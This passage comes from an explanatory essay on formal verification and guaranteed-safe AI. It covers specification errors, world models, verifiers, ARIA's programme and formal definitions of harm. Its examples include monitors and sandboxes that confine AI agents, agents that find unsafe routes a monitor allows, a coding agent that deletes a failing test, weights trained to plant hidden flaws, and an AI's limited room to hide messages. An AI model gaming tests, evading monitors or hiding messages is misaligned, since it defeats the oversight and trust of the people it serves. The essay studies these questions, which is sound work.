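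AI agents worked out such rules from the code and documentation of 29 real libraries and built the harnesses. Lim and colleagues checked the harnesses by hand and published them as a challenge to others. They expect the proofs to be harder than those for fuzz harnesses, because a proof must cover arbitrarily long sequences of calls and all the state the library keeps between calls.

This approach removes one cause of missed bugs, but the list of legal uses is also a specification, and it may be wrong. If the agents had concluded that a program may read from a stream only once, the new harness would miss the same bug as the old one. The theorem is also still only about crashes, so a read function that always returned zeros instead of the data would satisfy it.

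### Translating intentions into formal language

Language models can also draft specifications from English descriptions. The drafts usually have correct grammar, but their meaning is less reliable. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies of how to specify and check the plans of AI agents. On one benchmark, between 24.8% and 34.2% of the models' translations had the right meaning.

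The models were translating requests into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). In PDDL, a user describes a set of objects, a starting situation and a goal, and a separate program called a planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Suppose the request is "put the red block on the blue block and leave the green one where it is". A translation with only the goal "red is on blue" is valid PDDL, and the planner will find a solution, but that solution may move the green block because the translation omits the instruction to leave it in place.

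The benchmark figure comes from a single benchmark in one planning language, so it is not a general error rate. The review also includes studies from as far back as 2022, and current models may do considerably better. Dantas and colleagues give the lowest grade of certainty to seven of their nine main claims, each of which rests on one or two studies in narrow domains. About a quarter of the specifications in the vericoding benchmark were faulty, which is a much lower rate, but either rate would be too high for a safety specification.

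Errors also add up when a specification has many parts. If a model translates each requirement correctly 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will translate a set of ten without error only about 35% of the time.

An AI system can also write a specification directly from the code, without an English description. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code product at Anthropic, asked a Claude model to formalise one of the company's software packages. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus welcome this as a way to find bugs but argue that it does not yet show whether the code is correct. The model had chosen what to prove, and a specification derived from a program can easily repeat the program's mistakes.

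Microsoft's division of labour, in which people review the formal standards, avoids this problem but takes up experts' time. It is practical when the standard is much shorter than the proofs and reviewers can check it against an authoritative text. No such text exists for a request such as "manage my email sensibly".

### Testing a specification

A program can meet a faulty specification, so people need other ways to find the faults. One is to test the specification on examples, although correct answers can reveal only that it is too strong, which happens when it rejects one of them. The faulty vericoding specification accepts the correct answer to its test case, so checking that answer would not have revealed the fault. To discover that the specification is too weak, someone has to try a wrong answer, such as the empty list, and see that the specification accepts it.

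A tool can produce wrong answers automatically by making a small change to a working program, such as deleting a line or replacing "at most" with "less than". It then looks for a proof that the changed program still meets the specification. If it finds one, either the change was harmless or the specification is too weak, and a person has to decide which. In the stream library, the correct and faulty read functions differ by one subtraction. The theorem from the fuzz harness is true of both, which would warn a tester that the theorem doesn't depend on the subtraction. Cheap proofs make this method much more practical, because every changed program needs its own proof attempt and nobody would pay for hundreds of them at seL4's price.

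Testing a specification against slightly altered versions of a program can't reveal a requirement that the programmer never considered. Suppose a login system should lock an account after ten wrong passwords, but neither the programmer nor the author of the specification thought of this. Every altered version will also lack the lock, and the specification won't reject any of them for that.

Another check is to compare two versions of a specification, as the Rocq textbook does for "sorted". Lim and colleagues do something similar. One agent writes the harness, another writes the temporal rules, and a final step reconciles them. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic had an unusually good reference to compare against. Software confirmed that the theorem its agents had proved matches the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Fermat's statement takes one line, and mathematicians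 agree about what it means. Most software has no such reference, and if two copies of the same language model write the two versions, both may get the request wrong in the same way.

Before trying to prove anything about a function, Andrews and Zhang ran their Lean copy and the CPython original on tens of thousands of inputs and checked that the results agreed. A second agent, which had not written the copy, then reviewed the work. This is strong evidence that the copies are accurate, and it was easy to collect because CPython produces an answer for any input. Only people can supply the answers for a specification of what people want. Tens of thousands of careful judgements would take a great deal of work, and people would disagree about some of them.

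### The parts of an AI system that proofs can reach

A language model runs on ordinary software and hardware, much of which has properties that engineers can state exactly. A compiler for neural networks is correct if the program it produces computes the same function as the original network. A sandbox, which confines an agent's programs to certain files and network connections, is correct if nothing inside it can reach any others. Chips also have properties that can be stated exactly, and Keles mentions that the company Harmonic already uses AI to verify hardware designs.

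*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) introduces Keystone, a project with researchers at Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland to verify the software that passes users' requests to a language model and returns its answers. The dangers include an attacker shutting the service down and data leaking between customers whose requests share a graphics processor (GPU). A first attempt to rule out leaks might require that one customer's answer never depends on what another customer asks. Engineers would then have to decide whether the time an answer takes also counts, since delays can reveal what else the machine is doing, but they can make that choice and write it down.

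ARIA, a British research agency, funds Keystone through its Safeguarded AI programme. In the programme's call for proposals, ARIA argued that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". The same reasoning applies to the finished software, because an agent cannot escape from a sandbox through a flaw that isn't there, whatever the agent is trying to do. As AI models become better at finding and exploiting software flaws, proofs that rule out such flaws could become an important part of safety. These proofs will need better machine models first, because the 123-library project covered only single-threaded programs, and software that serves many users on GPUs is more complicated.

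None of this determines what the model does within the limits. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a program that fails a test, and the agent deletes the test. If the agent had permission to change the test file, even a perfectly verified sandbox would allow the deletion. Stricter permissions could protect the test files, but sometimes the test is wrong and the agent should change it, so whoever writes the permissions has to know whether the test is wrong.

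Blocking individual actions can also fail to make an agent safe. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that carry out transactions for users, in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. No one has yet replicated the study, but a proof that the monitor met its specification would not have changed the result, because the monitor allowed those routes.

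A proof about the server has a similar limit. Suppose someone proves that the server always returns exactly what the model's weights produce, with no leaks. The proof treats the weights as data, so it would remain valid if the operator swapped in the weights of a model trained to put hidden flaws in its users' code.

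## Specifications of what may happen in the world

A specification has to cover an action's effects on the world to rule out harm more directly than a verified sandbox does. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a general scheme for writing such specifications.

### World model, specification and verifier

The scheme consists of a world model, a safety specification written in the world model's terms, and a verifier. The verifier checks that the system meets the specification within the world model, and it produces evidence that others can check.

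The AI system can be an opaque neural network of any size because its outputs, such as plans or control programs, take effect only if the verifier approves them. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that even a small language model's weights are intractable to reason about. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper, largely agrees but replies that the guarantees were never meant to be about the weights.

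Write M for the set of worlds that the model allows, φ for the specification and π for the system's policy, which is the rule that picks each action from what the system has observed so far. The guarantee is then

for every world w in M, Pr[π violates φ in w] ≤ p.

An ordinary proof of safety is the case p = 0. Because the bound must hold for every world in M, a model can leave some things open without assigning them probabilities. Suppose a delivery robot's brakes fail one time in a thousand, and a person may or may not step in front of it. If the model assigns no probability to the person stepping out, M contains worlds where they do and worlds where they don't. The probability of a collision is 0.001 in the worst of these worlds, so p = 0.001 holds however people behave. A forecast that people step out one time in ten would lower the bound to 0.0001, but that would be too low if people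 stepped out more often.

Dalrymple and colleagues define a world model as a function that takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of policy and world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The world model must cover every future effect that is relevant to the specification, which is a demanding condition. They also require that a system can satisfy the specification completely. A requirement that a tank not overflow meets this condition, but a reward with no upper limit does not, because the system would always have a reason to seek more.

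The paper grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked, not by how feasible it is.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A pool of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models people have made | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
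| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | Logic at the top level, with neural networks defining some concepts | Automated search for failures, using only inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | The same search, also using the system's internal states |
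| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known degree of coverage after a finite time |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including proofs that it is zero |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

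Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Machine-written proofs have since made level 9 much easier to reach for ordinary software, so more of the remaining difficulty is in the world model and the safety specification. A level 4 specification can have the same weakness as a learned classifier of harmful answers, because a neural network determines what the specification's key terms mean.

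The paper acknowledges that the specification is hard to write for a general system. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful may depend on many facts about the user's life, so the world model would need to contain them. Engineers could instead require the chatbot never to give advice that it "believes" to be harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. "Harm" also has borderline cases, even though researchers have proposed formal definitions.

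### A water tank

A water tank illustrates what this kind of guarantee covers. The tank can hold 100 units, and water flows in at 0 to 3 units an hour. A controller checks the level once an hour. If the level is 90 or more, the controller opens a valve for the next hour, which drains 4 units an hour. Otherwise the valve stays closed. The specification is that the level never exceeds 100.

If the level starts below 93, it stays below 93. Suppose it is below 93 at some check. If it is below 90, the valve is closed and at most 3 units arrive in the next hour, so the level remains below 93. If it is 90 or more, the valve is open and water leaves faster than it can arrive, so the level falls. In both cases the level is below 93 throughout the hour and at the next check, where the same argument applies. The tank therefore never overflows, and p = 0.

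The world model here consists of the limits on the inflow, the valve's drain rate, and the assumption that the sensor and valve work. It does not predict the inflow, which could be steady, erratic or the worst case within those limits. The model is a sound overapproximation as long as the real inflow stays between 0 and 3.

Then a storm brings 15 units an hour. If the last check found a level of 89, the valve is closed and the tank overflows after 44 minutes. The proof is still valid, because it shows only that the tank does not overflow if the inflow is at most 3 units an hour.

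The engineers could widen the model to allow an inflow of up to 15 units an hour. The proof would then fail, because the level could rise by 11 units an hour even with the valve open. They would need a valve that drains at least 15 units an hour, and they would have to open it at 85, since 15 units could arrive before the next check. The tank would then hold less water in normal weather. If the model set no limit on inflow, no valve would be large enough.

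Dalrymple and colleagues suggest putting a number on the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For example, if the model is wrong only when there is a storm, and the chance of a storm is one in 10,000 each hour, the policy is safe with probability at least 99.8% for a day but only 42% for a year. Someone still has to estimate ε, which is difficult for rare events.

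### Models that include people

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that models good enough for a guarantee are out of reach for the most serious AI threats. He compares the proposal with the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the lander's software would not make it fail. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk in Mars missions, so perfect verification of the software would leave the other 80%.

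Dickson also argues that a precise model of harm to people would need detailed data about human bodies and minds. Google researchers spent years mapping about one-millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model can set an upper limit of 50 on a temperature without predicting its exact value, and the proof about the tank needed a limit on the inflow but no weather forecast. This answers the demand for complete data well, but the limit still has to be correct. Ammann's example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The developers could not easily model the soft rubber of the bat, so they represented it with three extra springs, and the robot could still beat most people. The approximation was useful, but as Ammann acknowledges, it came with no certified limit on its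 error, so it had not been shown to be sound.

Human behaviour is harder to model than the behaviour of a material such as rubber. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate, and point out that such a model would itself be a general AI system. They propose specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the safety guarantee to hold for all of those behaviours.

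A model that allows everything people can do is useful when physical limits restrict them enough. Suppose the model lets pedestrians move in any direction at up to 3 metres a second, and a car takes two seconds to stop. Engineers can prove, without predicting how pedestrians will behave, that the car is safe if it keeps its path at least six metres from everyone. On a city street, though, such a car would hardly move. To make progress, it has to assume that people on the pavement mostly stay there, and then the model no longer allows everything that people can do.

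A model can limit people's physical movements by assuming a maximum walking speed, but there is no equivalent limit for their responses to language. If the model allows someone who reads a message to do anything afterwards, then for every message it includes a world in which the reader does something terrible. It also includes a world in which the reader does something terrible after receiving no message. Comparing each message with silence does not help, because the model also allows a reader who is harmless after silence and dangerous after reading a soup recipe. The verifier would have to reject everything. To approve the recipe, it needs a model that limits how people can respond to words, and nobody knows how to make such a limit both sound and informative.

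Hatfield-Dodds, who declined an offer to co-author the paper, calls the claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible "risible". Ammann mostly concedes the point for language. He does not consider guaranteed safe AI a promising way to build safe chatbots, and recommends it for fields with a solid scientific basis, such as electricity grids and supply chains. People affect those too, but often in such large numbers that their average behavior is predictable, so a grid operator doesn't need to know when a particular household will boil a kettle.

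Hatfield-Dodds and Ammann disagree about what the approach is for. Hatfield-Dodds complains that its advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when discussing feasibility, and about powerful general AI when discussing importance. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of uses, and that secure infrastructure would limit the damage other AI systems can do. This is a reasonable case for the work, but it does not provide a specification for the general systems themselves.

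Dalrymple and colleagues reply more ambitiously that if the most worrying AI systems are possible, namely those that could carry out complicated plans reliably, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. But a planner only has to predict the course of events it has chosen, and it can choose one that is easy to predict, whereas a safety guarantee requires accurate predictions about everything the system might cause. The planner's model may also consist of weights that no human can audit.

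### Forbidden states and human values

Ammann argues that a safety specification need not describe human values. Engineers can name the states that a system must never enter and specify its useful work separately. Control engineers use the term "reach-avoid problem" for the task of reaching a goal while avoiding forbidden states. For the tank, the forbidden states are levels above 100, and people can agree on that without agreeing about ethics.

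Agreement is harder when a second interest is involved. Suppose the valve drains onto a farmer's field, and the specification also forbids flooding the field. In a bad enough storm, either the tank overflows or the field floods, so no controller can satisfy both rules. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a "rulebook" that ranks some rules above others. A ranking would settle the conflict, but someone has to decide whether the field matters more than the tank. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan for ARIA's research programme, Ammann (2026) accepts that specifications contain choices about acceptable risk and competing preferences. The plan treats how the people affected should make those choices as an open research problem.

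Sometimes the forbidden states are hard to define. Hatfield-Dodds proposes the exercise of writing a specification for a biology laboratory that blocks unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of the biologist Kevin Esvelt. A sample in a freezer may be the start of a vaccine or of a weapon, depending on what people intend to do with it, and a description of the freezer's contents does not include that intention.

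*Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) lists projects that could advance the field. One commenter on the list doubted that current philosophy understands human values well enough to formalise them. The commenter, who had worked in cryptography, recalled that researchers there took decades to define properties that seemed much simpler. Omohundro agreed that the philosophical questions matter in the long run, but wanted to begin with narrower rules, such as those of voting systems and prediction markets.

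Forbidding certain states of the world avoids the need for a level 7 specification, which would cover everything people want. It works best where people already agree on what would be a disaster and an instrument can detect it. For example, people can agree on what water level is dangerous, and a gauge can measure it. They don't agree on what counts as misleading the public, and no instrument can detect it.

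### Short horizons and a backup controller

Guarantees are easier to give for short periods, since the model has less time to go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest letting an AI system run for a fixed time, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. Ammann describes an arrangement in which an advanced controller, which can be completely opaque, runs most of the time, while a simple baseline controller is ready to take over. The verifier only has to check, a step or two ahead, that the advanced controller will keep the system in states from which the baseline controller can return it to safety.

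In the tank, the baseline controller opens the valve. With an inflow of at most 3, the level falls whenever the valve is open, so this prevents an overflow from any level up to 100. Suppose an AI system runs the valve with the goal of keeping the tank as full as possible. If the hourly check finds a level of 97 or less, the AI can operate the valve in any way for the next hour, because at most 3 units can arrive. If the level is above 97, the baseline controller takes over. The tank never overflows, and the proof doesn't depend on how the AI works.

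This advantage makes Hatfield-Dodds's point about intractable weights much less important in such cases. But the baseline controller relies on the same world model. If the storm arrives when the level is 97 and the valve is closed, the tank overflows in 12 minutes. Engineers could add a runtime monitor, which compares observations with the model and switches to the backup when they disagree. The monitor would detect the storm at once and the backup would open the valve, but the tank would still overflow after 16 minutes. The backup therefore needs another way to keep the tank safe, such as a spillway.

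Hatfield-Dodds likes runtime monitoring but says a real guarantee would make it pointless. That seems too harsh, because the guarantee depends on an assumption about the inflow, and the monitor checks that assumption. Still, a monitor is useful only if there is time to act and something effective to do.

A general AI system can take many actions that restoring a backup would not undo, such as leaking a password or arguing with a customer. A specification could forbid irreversible actions, but nearly every action is irreversible in some respect, so the specification would also have to define which respects matter.

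Harm can also build up slowly. An AI system that schedules maintenance for an electricity grid could pass a safety check every day while putting off repairs, until worn equipment fails months later. The daily check can prevent this if the world model includes wear and the specification limits it. Engineers would probably include wear in transformers because they know about it, but they are less likely to include a slow effect that nobody has thought of.

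### "Does not exploit human psychology"

Ammann says the scheme is meant for AI systems that may be too dangerous to interact with directly, partly because they could model and exploit human psychology. A commenter who had studied program synthesis asked how to specify that a system does not do this.

A rule against changing people's minds would be too strong a safeguard against manipulation, because good teaching changes minds. A rule against using emotion would stop an advertiser from using fear to sell something useless, but it would also stop a health service from frightening a smoker into quitting. A better rule would allow only influence that people would approve of if they understood how it worked. Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications based on hypothetical judgements of this sort, such as how a group of wise humans would judge an outcome. The world model would then have to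 predict that judgement, which moves the difficult part of the specification into the model.

Ammann instead proposes limiting how much influence the AI can have. Suppose the verifier requires proof that the proposed solution is correct and that no other solution is. The AI can then only give that answer or decline to answer, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. If there are 1,024 acceptable answers, its choice among them conveys up to ten bits, which leaves a little room for a hidden message. This approach doesn't require a definition of manipulation, because the question determines almost everything that reaches the user.

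This is an elegant solution for problems with one right answer, or nearly one. The same commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work is like that. Many calculations have a single right answer, and adding tie-breaking rules can give some planning problems one too. Advice, teaching and most writing have an enormous number of acceptable answers, and they would also give a manipulative system the most opportunity.

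### The DNA synthesiser

In 2023 Max Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that machines that make DNA to order should come with a proof that they cannot make dangerous sequences. This example became the standard test case in the dispute, although the participants have not always had the same specification in mind.

Omohundro says the idea was a list of approved sequences, which a biosafety board might draw up. The machine would make a sequence only if it was on the list. This specification is no harder to write than the one for sorting. The board would judge what is harmful, and the proof would show that no one, including a hostile AI system, could make the machine depart from the list. However, researchers could not order anything new until the board had approved it. The proof also covers only what the machine makes, and customers may use approved sequences in ways the board did not foresee.

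Dalrymple and colleagues mention machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which would leave research freer. Whoever writes that specification has to decide how different a sequence must be from a listed pathogen before the machine may make it. In a much more ambitious example from their paper, an AI system verifies for any given sequence that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit. This uses a world model of how molecular structure relates to disease.

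Dickson objects to this last version. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus will affect someone would require simulating the virus and the whole human body, with its 36 trillion cells, over years. In 2022 a leading research group simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Hatfield-Dodds says that a proof of safety for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

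Ammann answers that a guarantee does not need a precise prediction. For example, a virus has to use its proteins to get into human cells. One could model how each protein the virus encodes interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch about 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair lets the virus in, it cannot infect a human. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work, but a safety test can be stricter than necessary.

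This is a much smaller task than simulating a body, which shows how a well-chosen overapproximation can make a problem easier, but Ammann says it is still beyond current capabilities. It also covers only one way of causing harm. A sequence might instead encode a toxin or a virus that attacks crops, and Dickson mentions sequences that someone inserts directly into a human cell's DNA. Each would need its own test. The combined guarantee would cover only the dangers biologists had listed, and showing that their list was complete would be hard.

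Even the simple approved list has to work in a physical machine. Dickson asks how buyers could know that the machine they receive matches the one in the proof, with no hidden changes to its circuits. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system, and agrees that these require tamper-resistant hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs left out.

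### A bet about a lock

Goldhaber and Omohundro's list of projects includes a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked. Hatfield-Dodds predicted that nobody would attempt this or that the attempt would fail, and called it "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach". A co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* accepted a bet, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. Those stakes are fair if the chance of success is one in eleven.

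Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if there is no formally verified design for an unpickable lock, or if fewer than three working copies exist. If the lock exists, experts get the design in advance and have until the end of 2027 to pick it. As of early December 2026, no such lock seems to have appeared, so Hatfield-Dodds will probably win. A win by default would be weak evidence that the lock is impossible, since nobody may have tried very hard to build one. It would be better evidence for another of Hatfield-Dodds's complaints, that the field has produced detailed papers but no demonstration.

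Omohundro has sketched how such a lock might work. In ordinary locks, the part that senses the key's shape also checks whether the shape is right, and lockpickers exploit this. A better design would use separate parts for these two jobs, so that nothing an attacker can reach reveals anything about the correct key. Omohundro adds that the proof would depend on a definition of "mechanical picking" and a sufficiently accurate model of the physics.

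The definition may be the harder part. In May 2026, Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock* described the defeat of a supposedly unpickable lock, which apparently had no formal proof. One reader commented that operating any lock must cause some internal difference that a good enough instrument could detect from outside. Another replied that unpickable locks do exist if the attacker's effort is limited. Both could be right, because a proof can cover only the attacks that its model includes.

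### Whether to demand proof

Omohundro argues that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe. Powerful AI systems will probably find and exploit every weakness that exists, so engineers can no longer count on weaknesses going unnoticed. He thinks critics mistake this argument for a claim that formal methods make safety easy.

This is most convincing for software under attack, where a single flaw can be enough for an attacker and testing has often missed flaws for years. It is less convincing for safety in general. An unverified sorting program may still be correct, and wide margins and repeated inspection can make systems safe. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. But Dickson observes that structural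 engineers' models give estimates of how a bridge will behave, not guarantees.

Even if Omohundro is right that safety requires a proof, people may not be able to write the specification the proof would need. If no one can, the conclusion might be that people should not build such systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are among the most pessimistic writers about advanced AI, yet they do not think proof should be the standard. One can think that current methods fall far short of safety without thinking that safety requires a proof.

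### ARIA's change of plan

The largest attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice has been ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which is due to finish at the end of 2027. David Dalrymple, the paper's first author, designed it. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verifier acting as a gatekeeper. The programme had separate parts for developing the mathematical tools, training AI systems to use them, and applying them in areas such as energy and supply chains.

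ARIA cancelled the training part in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for training went to the tools instead. ARIA later dropped its planned second call for projects that control physical systems. The programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*, says that rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Showing that gatekeepers work reduces the danger much less if anyone can use such a system without one.

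Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The revised plan, from May 2026, is to make society more resilient by giving AI agents better tools for producing verified software, hardware and models. The first applications are eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents and on protecting the code in Android devices. Physical systems remain a longer-term aim, and earlier projects on them are continuing to their planned end. Ammann suggests that scientific models in fields such as epidemiology and climate may have to be verified for consistency rather than correctness.

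ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics, not to the impossibility of specifying the physical world. The change means that the programme's next results will mostly concern software, where good specifications are easier to write. The new plan also funds research on how people can check specifications and the assumptions around them.

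## Formal definitions of harm, deception and corrigibility

A list of forbidden states leaves out how a state came about. This is enough for a water tank, where any level above 100 is a failure. But some hospital patients die of their disease and others of their treatment, and a specification for a medical AI system has to treat these deaths differently, so it needs a definition of harm. A specification for a general AI system would probably also need definitions of deception and of corrigibility, the property of accepting correction or shutdown by the people responsible for the system. Researchers have proposed exact definitions of all three.

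### Two treatments with equal survival

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the view, common in philosophy, that an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Their main example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, so 80% also survive. But treatment 2 kills some patients who would have recovered untreated, which treatment 1 never does. Doctors therefore prefer treatment 1, although a specification that only counts deaths would rate the two equally.

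To measure the difference, Richens and colleagues compare the action a, which led to the outcome y, with a default action, which here is no treatment:

harm = Σ P(y* | a, y) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y)).

The sum runs over every outcome y* the default might have produced. P(y* | a, y) is the probability that the default would have produced y*, given that a in fact led to y, and U(y) is how good outcome y is for the person. The "max" drops cases where the default would have been worse, so benefits to some patients don't cancel harm to others.

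Computing this probability requires a structural causal model, a set of equations that determine each variable from its causes and background factors. To find what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment, one keeps that patient's background factors, changes the treatment and solves the equations again. In the example, half the patients would recover untreated, 40% resist treatment 1 and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. If these factors are independent, 10% of patients (0.5 × 0.2) would recover untreated but die of treatment 2. With survival worth 1 and death worth 0, the expected harm is 0.1 for treatment 2 and 0 for treatment 1. The survival rates are the same because treatment 2 also saves more patients who would otherwise have died (40% of all patients, compared with 30%).

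A system can take harm into account by maximising expected utility minus λ times expected harm, where a larger λ means more reluctance to cause harm. Richens and colleagues used a model of how patients respond to the drug aripiprazole and found a dose with 90% less expected harm than the most effective dose and only 2% less benefit. They also proved that no objective based only on actions, circumstances and outcomes can replace the harm term. Under mild conditions, for any such objective, some change in the environment will make a system that maximises it choose a needlessly harmful action, even if the system retrains after the change.

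### What trials cannot measure

The figure of 0.1 depends on the assumption that allergy to treatment 2 is independent of whether a patient would recover untreated. Treatment 2 harms nobody if the only allergic patients are those who would have died anyway, but it harms 20% of patients if every allergic patient would have recovered untreated. A clinical trial would give the same results in all these cases, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. Sawant and Stensrud (2025) make this objection in a critique also called *Counterfactual Harm*.

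Trial data still give an upper limit on the harm, which is the kind of bound a safety proof needs. But the limit is 20% for both treatments because their trial results are identical, and telling them apart requires knowledge of the biology. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a related measure for systems that learn by trial and error. The measure is the share of individuals who do worse under the action that is better on average, which also depends on a comparison nobody can observe directly.

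Sawant and Stensrud's second objection concerns choices among more than two options. They imagine three ways to handle latent tuberculosis and rank six possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects). Without treatment, a sixth of patients get outcome 1 and the rest get 4. Strong antibiotics give half of patients outcome 2 and the other half 5. Weak antibiotics give a sixth of patients outcome 6 and the rest 3. If a patient's results under the different options are independent, strong antibiotics do better than no treatment for 58% of patients, weak antibiotics do better than strong ones for 58%, and no treatment does better than weak antibiotics for 69%. A hospital that always switched to an option that helped more patients than it harmed would move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to no treatment.

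Sawant and Stensrud prefer to call a treatment harmful if it lowers average utility. That standard never produces a circular ranking, and trials can measure average utility. But it rates the two treatments with 80% survival as equally good, when the counterfactual definition was meant to distinguish them. The circular ranking also depends on changing the default with each comparison. If the hospital compares every option with no treatment, each option gets a single number and the ranking is consistent.

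### A second thief

Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice had not. Bob would have lost his clubs either way, so the formula gives zero harm, although Alice plainly harmed him. Philosophers call this problem preemption.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, solve this problem with a definition of causation that Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed for such cases. An action causes an outcome if changing the action would change the outcome while certain other facts stay as they actually were. If we hold fixed the fact that Eve stole nothing and remove Alice's theft, Bob keeps his clubs, so Alice's theft caused his loss.

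In their definition, an action harms a person if the outcome is worse for the person than some default level of utility, and if taking the action rather than an alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one. They call the harm strict if, in addition, the alternative would not actually have led to an even worse outcome.

Richens and colleagues can also handle the second thief. They calculate the direct effect of Alice's theft on Bob and block its effect on Eve. Beckers and colleagues object that whoever builds the model can then get the answer they want by choosing which effects to block. Richens and colleagues reply with two cases to show that some choice is unavoidable. In one, a thief takes $1 from Bob, which prevents another thief from taking $2. In the other, a bystander shoots Bob to spare him death by torture. The cases have the same causal structure, but Richens and colleagues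 judge that the thief harmed Bob and the bystander, overall, did not. The definition of Beckers and colleagues could also distinguish the cases, but only if someone set a different default for each.

Holding facts fixed gives the right answer about Alice, but it can give the wrong one in other cases. In another example from Richens and colleagues, an officer does not try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. If the officer had tried, this sniper would have held fire, but a second one would have shot the soldier instead, so the officer could not have saved him. But the second sniper never actually fired, and if that fact is held fixed, a rescue would have succeeded. Under the causal definition, the officer therefore harmed the soldier.

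Causation itself is still a subject of research. For example, *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) deals with systems in which some quantities change continuously. Earlier work had only a preliminary definition of a cause in such systems.

### Choosing the default

Whether an act counts as harm under Beckers and colleagues' definition depends on the default utility. They count leaving no tip as harm in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one, even though the waiter is worse off without the tip in both cases. A follow-up paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), takes the customary 20% tip as the default. Beckers and colleagues also treat disputes about euthanasia as disagreements about the right default for a patient in great pain.

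They see this flexibility as a strength, and it probably is one in an account of how people talk about harm. But a specification has to settle every case in advance, so someone would have to set the default for every situation the system might meet. Richens and colleagues use a default action rather than a default utility, but they also leave the choice to whoever uses the definition.

The verdict also depends on which alternatives the model includes. Beckers and colleagues describe an autonomous car that detects a stationary car eight seconds ahead. Its designers assumed that a driver needs ten seconds to take over, so instead of alerting its driver, Bob, the car steers into the safety fence and injures him. Doing nothing would have injured him much more severely. If the model includes only those two options, the car harmed Bob, but not strictly. Bob insists that he would have swerved to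 safety if the car had alerted him. If the model includes that option and Bob is right about his driving, the harm is strict. Bob and the manufacturer can therefore agree on the formula and on what happened, but disagree about whether the harm was strict.

A car has a few options in those eight seconds, but a chatbot has an enormous number of possible answers, and one of them is nearly always better than the one it gave. Whether an imperfect answer counts as harm therefore depends almost entirely on the default.

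### A definition of deception

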